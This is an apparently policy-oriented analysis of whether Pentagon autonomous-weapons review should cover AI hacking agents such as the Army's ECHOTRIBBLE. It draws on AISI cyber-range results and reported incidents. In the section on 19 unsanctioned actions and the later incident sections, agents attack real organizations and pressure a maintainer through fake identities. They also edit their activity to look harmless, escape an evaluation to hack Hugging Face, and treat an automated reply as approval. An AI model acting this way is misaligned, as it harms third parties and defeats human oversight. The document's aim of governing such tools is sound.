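ECHOTRIBBLE is at an early stage. The organizers considered 65 proposals, heard presentations from five companies in early October, and on 8 October picked one candidate for a future contract, according to KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026). Nobody outside the program knows whether a working tool exists. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including those about how it would prevent unintended damage. The documents are good evidence of what the Army wants, but contractors often deliver less than a military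 asks for.

Two experts raised concerns about the program that resemble the case for review, though neither was discussing the directive. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company. He asked whether, if the enemy had set up its operation in an American water utility, an agent might pass through the utility "and take that down too". William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation said the military trusts young Marines with loaded weapons because they know enough about the world to recognize what they shouldn't do, and that current public AI lacks that knowledge.

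Army Cyber Command more closely supervises the agents it already uses. Since April, its Task Force Lexington has been building agents to do the work of analysts and data engineers. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that it would use agents to secure, defend and attack networks, and that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He told DefenseScoop (2026) that the command had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf".

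Eubank also said that none of the agents had "strayed to this point", which he credited to a tight framework, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. That is somewhat reassuring, but the agents have had little opportunity to stray, because they have worked in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and on the Army's own network. He wants to reduce the guardrails gradually as the agents prove reliable, which is a sensible way to build trust in them. But the command would be judging its own agents, whereas senior review would require officials outside the command to agree.

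Through a second effort, Project Griffin, the Army wants defensive agents that respond to intrusions on its own networks without waiting for a person to act. It received 108 submissions and planned to award two contracts in October. An agent that only protects the Army's own computers is probably not a weapon system, so Project Griffin adds little to the case for review unless the Army lets its agents strike back.

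US Cyber Command has disclosed less about its plans. In April its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, expressed interest in companies that do not rely on a single maker's AI model, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). By then the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reported that Cyber Command and the NSA have also set up a task force to put commercial models on top-secret networks. The models could be for sorting intelligence or for hacking, so none of this proves that Cyber Command has an agent that attacks by itself.

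### How well agents can hack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can hack by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range and averaged 22 steps over all its attempts. The next-best model averaged 16. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish.

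In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The table combines the results for both ranges, with the Zero Energy counts taken from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

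| Range | Model | Attempts that took over the network |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, not counting one run that a technical fault cut short |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route to the target. The models received only a goal, and they found their way in by running experiments and building their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the people who built the network didn't know how an agent would get through it, a commander approving an attack on an enemy's network wouldn't either. The commander could approve the goal but would have to trust the agent to choose the method.

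The test was easier than a real attack on a well-defended enemy. No human defenders were watching, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI acknowledged earlier in 2026 that its ranges also lacked active defenders.

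In Zero Energy, the models went after the target AISI had given them, so it isn't evidence that agents disobey. But it shows that military agents could soon be useful enough for commanders to want them.

### The 19 unsanctioned actions

AISI accidentally found stronger evidence of disobedience. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The models were allowed to attack these networks and to use the internet to download tools. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the ranges and acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

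In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The code never got in, because a person spotted it. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow.

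Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. These numbers are not reliable failure rates, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and some agents built on what others had left. This sharing between agents would also complicate tests of a military tool, since an agent that behaves well alone might still behave badly in a group.

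AISI concluded that the agents were trying to finish the task it had set them. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior". An agent that edits its activity to look harmless seems to have some idea of how people will judge it. The case therefore doesn't fit very well with Marcellino's explanation that AI can't be trusted like a Marine because it lacks knowledge of the world.

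Two problems with the test's instructions probably contributed to the misbehavior, but AISI found that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope.

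Some of the test's odd conditions would be normal for a military agent. Cyber Command could not use a model whose filters blocked hacking, so the missing filters made the test more like a military operation. Enemy networks are also hard to break into, and AISI thinks very hard tasks make models more likely to break the rules.

Cyber Command would presumably give an agent stricter orders than AISI did and watch it as it worked, whereas AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the agents during the test. AISI also could not tell how far the agents believed the scenario was fictional. A military agent that knew its targets were real might be more careful.

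### Simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI then tested whether agents would repeat this behavior in a simulation, again with the filters against hacking turned off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people rely on, and here that software was outside the scope of the task.

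AISI also rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. This weakens the argument that better orders would have prevented the July incident, although the new instructions could have made such attacks much less frequent.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but it protects people only if someone competent answers. A military operator supervising twenty agents late at night might approve a request without reading it closely, and an agent inside an enemy's closed network might have nobody to ask.

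The 29.2% figure comes from a test in which AISI used what it had learned from earlier incidents to look for this behavior, so it doesn't estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would do this in ordinary use. The model may also have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI's own test gave nearly the opposite result. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

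An agent's tendency to exceed its orders probably depends heavily on the situation, so a good result in one test is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. The Pentagon tests cyber weapons under a Department of Defense instruction that it reissued in July 2026. To find out whether an agent will exceed its orders, testers would have to put it in situations where breaking them is the easiest way to succeed.

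### The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to Help Net Security. AISI's agents, by contrast, had permission to use the internet and did not try to break out of their test environment.

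The escape is the most worrying part for a military tool. A commander might rely on software barriers to keep an agent inside certain networks, but hacking agents are designed to get past barriers. The military might build stronger barriers than OpenAI did, though it would have to test them against the agent to find out.

Anthropic disclosed later in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, and it eventually identified four incidents. In each one, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, and the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic ran automated scans of its records and found no other cases as severe.

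These four incidents are weaker evidence of disobedience than AISI's, because Claude had been told its targets were for practice. They look more like a gunner on a training range firing at a real truck because someone marked the map wrongly. But Directive 3000.09 covers human error as well as faulty machines. The military could make the same mistake with a hacking agent during an exercise, and a tool that checked whether its targets were real would be safer than one that relied on its instructions.

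The day AISI published its findings, a second outside testing organization disclosed hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, and some of the break-ins succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Senior review probably would not have prevented accidents like these. They happened during testing, and the second approval comes after most testing is over. Even the first approval could come too late to prevent an accident in an early experiment. The directive's general rules on design and testing would matter more here than the two approvals.

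### Speed and spread

A single intrusion by a hacking agent can last long enough for an attentive operator to step in, which weakens the claim that these agents act too fast for people to follow. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution to Zero Energy took more than five hours. Criminals have moved faster with ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that the FBI warned about in November 2026. In some attacks, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026).

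AISI's July incident suggests that noticing a problem is harder than stopping it. The agents acted against real people and organizations from 25 to 28 July, until a general security alarm picked up unusual traffic. AISI then shut down every run within an hour. The operators of an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE's could take even longer to notice a problem, since the Army wants the agent to send back as little as possible.

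Speed is a better argument when an agent responds to an incoming attack, because the whole exchange may take seconds. It also matters when many agents work at once. The Army designed Project Griffin with the possibility of thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks in mind, according to The Vanguard USA, and no operator could follow that many.

Malware has long been able to spread without AI, as Stuxnet showed. An AI agent could spread further by adapting its copies to different machines, as ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are supposed to do. According to Tom's Hardware, agents in Anthropic's experiments have already installed themselves on other hardware and replicated across a network.

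An agent can also reach many organizations without copying itself, by breaking into a service they share. The FBI described a compromise of one cloud-backup service that exposed more than 2,250 customer accounts. If a military agent took that route to a single enemy server, it could gain access to thousands of computers unrelated to its mission. Gaining access would not necessarily be an attack under the directive, but one careless command could then do extensive damage.

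### Whether cyber damage is reversible

A defender of the cyber exclusion could accept all of this and reply that the mistakes usually do little damage. A bomb that hits the wrong building kills people, whereas an agent that attacks the wrong server may only force someone to restore a backup. AISI found no harm from the 19 actions, and there are no reports that the Hugging Face or Anthropic incidents killed anyone. If most mistakes are easy to repair, the Pentagon could reasonably tolerate more of them in return for better tools.

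This is a good argument for lighter rules, but not for leaving cyber tools out of the directive. The Department of Defense wrote the directive to cover non-lethal force too, and even the jammers that are exempt from senior review have to follow its other rules. A jammer's effects usually end when someone switches it off, so they are easier to reverse than deleted files. At most, then, reversible damage justifies exempting hacking agents from senior review while holding them to the directive's other rules, as it does with those jammers.

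Some cyber damage is also hard to reverse. For ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army defines neutralizing a target to include disabling it permanently. Even repairable damage may take a while to fix. Some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, were down for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget. A repair that takes days may come too late for someone waiting for money to buy food.

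The danger is greater for infrastructure. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reported that Mythos had completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in about three of 10 attempts, though it marked the figures as unconfirmed. Industrial control systems run machinery such as pumps and generators. An agent that can attack them on purpose might also do so by mistake or as a shortcut to its goal. Some of the resulting harm could be irreversible, such as the death of a hospital patient during a blackout.

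An intrusion can also make a conflict worse before it damages anything. Suppose Cyber Command sends an agent to erase a Chinese hacking group's files, and the agent chooses a route through a Chinese power company's computers. If Chinese officials found it there, they would not know that the agent had chosen the route on its own. They might conclude that the United States was preparing to cut off the power, and respond before American officials could explain. If the agent had already erased itself and sent back almost nothing, American officials might not be able to explain what it had been doing.

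In September 2026, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security. Australia is an American ally, and the agent belonged to a company. If a US military agent broke into a hostile country's government system, that government would be much harder to convince that the break-in was an accident.

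Countries hack each other constantly without going to war, so a stray intrusion by an AI agent in peacetime would probably escalate to a diplomatic protest at most. An intrusion during a crisis would be more dangerous, but that is also when commanders would most want to use their agents.

Reversibility is therefore a strong objection when an agent can affect only the machines its operator has named and the owners can restore them quickly, but a weak one for an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE's, which would look for its own targets and could delete them.

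## Whether senior review could work for cyber software

The Pentagon says it left cyber tools out of Directive 3000.09 because other policies already cover them. Even if those policies have gaps, senior review may not be the way to fill them. Two approvals by top officials may suit a missile, which takes years to build and changes slowly, but they may work less well for a hacking tool that engineers can change every week.

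No official or expert seems to have made this practical case in full. The Pentagon and the White House have argued for deploying AI faster, but not hacking tools specifically. A search found nobody who has publicly opposed the review because of lost access, secrecy, single-target tools or espionage, so those arguments are reconstructions of what a Cyber Command official might say.

### Updates during a review

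In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) set a target of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and made the target a primary criterion for choosing which models to buy.

The target concerns the delay after a release, not how often new models come out. Senior review might leave an AI hacking agent running on an outdated model. Suppose that a company releases a new version of the agent's model every 60 days, and that one approval takes 180 days. On the day a new model comes out, Cyber Command asks for permission to field the agent. The company releases newer models on days 60, 120 and 180, so the agent is three models behind when officials approve it.

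If every new model needed its own 180-day approval, and officials reviewed one model at a time, they would approve the next version on day 360. The model in use would always be between 180 and 360 days old. Under the 30-day target, it would be between 30 and 90 days old.

The table shows how many updates would come out during reviews of different lengths, if each review starts on the day of an update.

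| Length of review | Changes to the tool, one a week | New models, one every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 | 0 |
| 30 days | 4 | 0 |
| 90 days | 12 | 1 |
| 180 days | 25 | 3 |
| 360 days (two approvals of 180 days) | 51 | 6 |

A 30-day review would therefore do little harm if only new models needed approval, but even a 10-day review would be too slow if officials had to approve every weekly change. This is a problem for any review that treats each update separately, whoever conducts it.

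The last row probably overstates the delay, because the first approval comes before formal development, when the builders may not have chosen a model. Horowitz said that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense, so engineers could keep experimenting with new models while they waited for the first approval. Only the second approval would delay the use of a finished agent.

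The most useful evidence would be how long past senior reviews took. The Department of Defense directive sets no deadline for either approval, and a search found no public figure for how long one takes. The yearly reports to Congress might give a rough idea if one report listed a weapon as under review and the next listed it as approved. The Pentagon could also publish an average without naming any weapons. The timing argument would be much weaker if the average were a month, but if it were a year, the Pentagon could not sensibly use the process for AI hacking agents without changing it.

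Hegseth's September 2026 memo on defenses against drones offers some indirect evidence. It is meant to cut the time for letting tested systems operate "from months to days or weeks", according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. So at least some Pentagon approvals have taken months, but Hegseth thinks they don't have to. Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. If testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable, officials should issue interim or time-limited approvals, ExecutiveGov reported.

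It is too early to tell whether the Pentagon will meet these targets. Hegseth was still issuing a corrected copy of the memo in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The 10 days start only when the lawyers have enough information, and for an AI hacking agent, producing that information may take longer than reading it.

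### Access that can vanish

Hacking often depends on opportunities that don't last. Suppose Cyber Command's operators find a flaw in an enemy's air-defense software in March, and the enemy fixes it in April. An agent still awaiting approval in May could no longer exploit the flaw.

Senior officials approve a weapon for a general kind of use and don't review every attack, so on the day Cyber Command found a flaw in a target, it could use an agent it had already fielded. The risk of losing access while waiting for approval is therefore not a strong objection to senior review. It is a bigger problem for the existing process of approving cyber operations, at least where the president has not delegated the decision.

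The objection is stronger when the agent needs new code to exploit the flaw. Code for breaking into one more brand of router would probably be covered by the agent's original approval, but code that let the agent copy itself might not be. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense could waive the review.

The January strategy may offer another way around senior review. Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that do not come from statute, and senior review comes from a Pentagon directive. But the directive assigns waivers to the deputy secretary, so it is unclear whether the board could waive the review. If it could, Congress might never be told. The law requires notice of waivers issued "under" the directive, according to a summary by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, and the Pentagon could claim that the board's waivers were not issued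 under it.

### When the model changes

A new AI model replaces the part of the agent that makes decisions, so it would almost certainly count as the kind of substantial change that requires a new senior review. If the agent had to go through both approvals again for every new model, it would fall behind, as the calculation shows.

But the officials decide how broad to make the original approval. If they approve an agent that runs on one named model, the approval covers no other model. They could instead approve a class of agents that stay within set limits. The directive would permit this because it requires no new review when an earlier approval covers the weapon.

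Suppose the officials approve agents that disable air-defense servers on closed military networks. Each agent must stay on the networks its commander has listed, stop after 48 hours, and ask an operator before switching targets. It must not be able to copy itself. The approval also includes a set of tests for new models. If the agent passes the tests with a new model, Cyber Command can use that model without going back to the senior officials. Otherwise it keeps the old one. If the builders want an agent that can copy itself, they have to request another review.

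CSIS proposed something similar in 2022 for weapons with software that engineers often retrain. If the Pentagon deleted the cyber exclusion, it would have to do much of the testing anyway, because it requires changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests to be tested to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. It wants testers to use automated tools whenever feasible.

The tests could be fairly quick to repeat, since the fastest agent took over AISI's hardest simulated network in a little more than five hours. Checking whether an agent stays within its limits would take more runs, because it may break them only occasionally. An agent that exceeds its orders in one run out of 100 has an 89% chance of getting through 12 runs without doing so. Testers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. With enough computers, they could do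 many of these runs at once and still meet the 30-day target.

Class approval would be dangerous without such tests, because a new model can behave very differently from the one it replaces. Officials who approved a class of agents because GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in AISI's supply-chain simulation would have learned almost nothing about GPT-6 Astra. The choice of test also matters a lot, since GPT-6 Astra looked much safer in OpenAI's test than in AISI's.

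The officials could reduce this risk by making the approval expire after a year, or as soon as a new model hacks much better than those they considered. They should also avoid approving a class as broad as "agents that disable enemy computers", because that would allow almost anything.

Class approval also depends on knowing when the model has changed, since a company might update it without telling the military. In NSPM-11, the White House required contracts or other measures to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. The government therefore already has to approve some model changes, and it could make passing the tests a condition of approval.

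A Pentagon software rule that took effect in September helps less. It requires teams to record which AI models and versions they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This covers a model that helps engineers write a hacking tool, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that runs inside the tool. The rule also exempts some classified and national security software.

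The need to repeat the review is therefore a good objection to any approval tied to one model, but a much weaker objection to approving a whole class with reliable tests.

### Secrecy and the shortage of reviewers

A hacking tool may stop working once the enemy learns which flaw it uses, so Cyber Command has good reason to tell as few people as possible about it. Senior review would involve many more people. The directive's working group has members from six Pentagon offices and four parts of the Joint Staff. One of those four handles cyber along with communications and computers, but Cyber Command is not itself a member.

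Secrecy is a reason to limit who sees what in any review. Reviewers of a cyber agent would mostly need to know what it is allowed to do and how it behaves when something goes wrong. They would rarely need to know which flaws it exploits in real enemy software, because testers could plant different ones in a practice network. The Pentagon keeps its reviews of physical weapons secret, and its lawyers already review some hacking tools.

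The shortage of qualified people is a harder problem. A good reviewer of AI hacking agents would have to understand AI and hacking, and hold the right security clearance. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is short of staff, and KJZZ quoted a congressional watchdog's finding that the Pentagon "is unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing". The division does not review weapons, so this is only indirect evidence. But if the Pentagon can't staff a small general AI office, it may struggle to find people for a more specialized job.

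Any serious review would need those people, whether they reported to three senior officials or to a colonel at Cyber Command. Senior review would also take up the officials' own time, which the Pentagon can't increase by hiring. The burden would depend on how many agents needed approval, and the Pentagon has not published an estimate. The number could be very small under the more lenient reading of the exemption for non-lethal force.

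### Tools built for a single target

Engineers sometimes build a hacking tool for one target and may use it only once. Requiring two senior approvals for such a tool seems excessive, especially when other officials must approve the operation anyway.

The objection is fair, but most of these tools would not need senior review. A tool that attacks only a target chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. An agent that might disable other machines on its way to the target could still need approval. Class approval would also help, because engineers could build many single-use agents to the same limits.

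The directive's testing rules would be harder to satisfy. A realistic test of a tool built for one target requires a good imitation of the enemy's network, which the engineers may only partly understand. Building the imitation could cost more than building the tool. But Cyber Command would often want a realistic test even if no rule required it, since a failed intrusion can reveal the methods used.

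### Defense that cannot wait

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton leads the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computer network. He said in November that without standardized systems, the military could not move "at the speed required to meet the changing operating environment" (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). He was not talking about weapons reviews, but someone could extend his point to argue that a network under attack can't wait for three officials to approve a response.

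Senior review wouldn't have to slow cyber defense, because it ends before the military fields a weapon. An agent that only protects the Pentagon's own computers probably isn't a weapon system, either. The Pentagon could also exempt cyber defense from review, as it does fast missile defenses, whose makers must still test them.

The Pentagon should be careful about exempting cyber agents from senior review if they can strike back at attackers. If the exchange takes seconds, an operator can't correct an agent that attacks the wrong computer, so the testing has to happen beforehand. That speed is a reason to review these agents more thoroughly.

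Defenders need to update their tools quickly when attackers change methods. Officials could not approve each update separately, but they could approve an agent's limits and let engineers change how it works within them.

### Espionage

The directive already excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so even without the cyber exclusion it would not cover an agent that can only copy files. Much military hacking is done to steal information, and it would be odd to treat that as the use of a weapon.

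But many agents could both copy and delete files. The National Security Agency is subject to the directive because it is part of the Defense Department. If the Pentagon treated every agent that could delete a file as a weapon, it might put much of the agency's hacking under rules for weapons.

Developers could make a separate version for spying, without permission to delete files or shut anything down. This would take more than removing the delete function, because an AI hacking agent can write its own code. Testers would have to check that the agent kept to its permissions even when breaking them would help it succeed. The same problem would come up in any review that treated weapons differently from spying tools, including the legal reviews that the Pentagon already conducts.

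### Falling behind rivals

The White House claims in NSPM-11 that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and wants the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". Hegseth went further in the January strategy, writing that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Imperfect alignment" presumably means that an AI system won't always do what people want. His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing and certification policies that hold up experiments and fielding.

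This is an argument against slow reviews of any kind, so it doesn't justify exempting hacking tools from a review that autonomous drones must go through. The United States is competing with the same rivals over drones too. NSPM-11, which Trump signed five months after Hegseth's strategy, also requires testing.

The harm from delays would also depend on which agents needed review. If China fields a better hacking agent, the United States mainly needs better defenses, and defensive agents that stay on American networks would probably not need senior review. Delaying offensive agents could still do harm if Cyber Command wanted to disable Chinese servers before an attack began.

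AISI's tests are the best evidence that delay matters. A military using GPT-5.6 Sol could fail against a network that a rival using GPT-6 Astra could break into every time. Commanders would have been most eager to use GPT-6 Astra, but it also attacked software outside its task more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulation, so it was the model that most needed checking.

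## Models and proposals for reviewing AI cyber tools

In October 2024, the Biden White House issued a public rule that singled out AI malware. President Trump appears to have rescinded it in June 2026. The general AI rules that still apply to military hacking agents are much vaguer, and no bill now before Congress clearly covers such agents.

### The Pentagon's AI ethical principles

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, on the advice of a panel of outside experts called the Defense Innovation Board:

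- Responsible: people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does.
- Equitable: the department tries to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and others can audit its data and methods.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and engineers test it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

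The Pentagon's AI ethical principles apply to its AI in combat and elsewhere, with no exception for cyber. Directive 3000.09 repeats them as a requirement for autonomous weapons, and the cyber exclusion removes only that repeated requirement. The principles therefore still apply to an AI hacking agent, even though the directive does not. Neither applies to a worm that follows a fixed script, because the worm contains no AI and the directive excludes cyber.

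But the principles don't specify who must check a hacking agent, or when. ECHOTRIBBLE's nearly silent, self-erasing agents would be hard to switch off or audit. The Army might answer that an agent would stop automatically at preset limits and that engineers could audit its design in advance. Those safeguards might be enough, but no public rule requires anyone outside the program to judge them.

Defense Secretary Hegseth does not appear to have withdrawn the principles, but he has weakened another safeguard, vendors' ability to restrict how the department uses their models. In January 2026 he ordered the department to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. A company that objected to unsupervised hacking agents could not use such a contract to stop the department from running them on its model.

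The Pentagon's September software instruction requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, MeriTalk reported. This would help if engineers used AI to write the code that keeps a hacking tool inside permitted networks. It probably doesn't help once an AI hacking agent is running, because the instruction requires review before new code joins a codebase, and an agent that writes code during an intrusion may never add it to one.

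According to LawAI, the defense act for fiscal 2026 also requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, and a steering committee of senior officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI. An assessment might show that a model tends to exceed its orders. But an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, its instructions and the network it is in, so assessing the model can't replace testing the agent.

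### The 2024 framework on AI malware

National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's order on AI in national security, came with a public document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. The framework banned some uses of AI and required agencies to apply extra safeguards to others, which it classed as "high-impact".

Its high-impact list did include malicious software that allows AI to write or rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risk unintended behavior, let the software spread by itself, or damage or disrupt critical infrastructure. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents, which would make new versions of themselves for other machines, look like a clear case.

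Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to assess its risks and benefits, test it in realistic conditions, and get an evaluation from someone who had not helped build it. Once the system was in use, the agency had to train its operators, make sure people oversaw its decisions, and keep monitoring it.

These safeguards resembled the checks in senior review, but they were easier to satisfy. The independent evaluator could work for the same agency, and no group of top officials had to agree. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a safeguard that got in the way of critical operations. The phrase about human oversight was vague enough that an agency could have claimed a single operator was overseeing dozens of agents. No public record shows whether the Pentagon ever applied the safeguards to a hacking tool.

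Even so, the framework weakens two of the explanations for the cyber exclusion, complexity and secrecy. It describes the most worrying kinds of AI malware in a few lines of a public document, without defining a cyberweapon or revealing any tool.

### The repeal and the missing replacement

In NSPM-11, the White House rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". It did not name the framework, but the guidance almost certainly included it, because it was issued under that memorandum. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The White House believed that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy".

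The repeal took effect at once, but the replacement was not due for 90 days. NSPM-11 required the budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computers, to issue a new policy on governing AI by 3 September 2026. A few news searches three months after the deadline found no such policy. As with the directive, officials may have finished it without publishing it.

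The new policy may not mention malware when it is published. The White House wants the policy to match the rules for other federal AI as far as appropriate, and cited the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 as the example. That memorandum requires testing and human oversight for high-impact AI, but it was written for civilian government. Its examples of high-impact uses include running power grids and deciding who gets federal benefits. If the drafters copied those examples and added nothing, the policy would require the military to be careful with AI that runs an American power grid but would not name AI that attacks a foreign one.

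NSPM-11 also ordered work that could be more useful for reviewing hacking agents. It gave the defense secretary, acting through the National Security Agency director, and the director of national intelligence until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. A separate plan for computing resources should include an AI test range. The White House defined "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and the memorandum does not exempt cyber tools from it.

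The choice of who writes the test methods is awkward because the same officer has traditionally led both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. That officer knows more about hacking than almost anyone else in government, but would be setting standards for their own tools. This fits the memorandum's general approach. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for AI.

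### Britain's rules on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Unlike the Pentagon's directive, which covers only weapons, JSP 936 applies to military AI in general, whether the AI is in a drone, a planning tool or an office program.

JSP 936 therefore covers AI hacking agents without a special clause, and it appears to have no equivalent of the American cyber exclusion. It would also cover an agent that only copies files, which is probably not a weapon, but not a worm that follows a fixed script.

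Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Project teams have to assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones to more senior people. This is closer to a threshold than to senior review, because the amount of scrutiny depends on the risk, not the type of machine.

The British model has an important gap for cyber. The National Cyber Force, which the ministry runs with the intelligence agency GCHQ, carries out Britain's offensive hacking. The ministry's rules don't bind GCHQ, and it is not public how the two divide responsibility for an agent they build together. It is also unclear how strictly anyone applies JSP 936 to secret tools. JSP 936 shows that a defense ministry can write one set of AI rules that covers cyber, but there is no public evidence that the rules have stopped or improved a hacking tool.

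### Deleting the exclusion

The 2026 debate about the directive has mostly ignored cyber. Just Security, for example, calls on the Pentagon to clarify how the directive applies to "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out several steps of an operation, but it doesn't discuss the cyber exclusion. A search found no published proposal for senior review of AI cyber tools, so the four options below are mostly hypothetical.

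The simplest change would be for the deputy secretary of defense to reissue the directive without paragraph 1.1.b(1), which excludes cyber capabilities. The directive would then cover nearly every agent built to do damage, and the three officials who approve drones would decide on any that needed senior review. The main weakness is that few would need it unless the drafters also rewrote the exemption for non-lethal force. They would also have to explain what it means to "engage" a computer.

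A CSIS proposal by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would change the directive to treat the software that commands drones as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator. They argue that the decision to strike increasingly happens in that software. Their proposal would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction".

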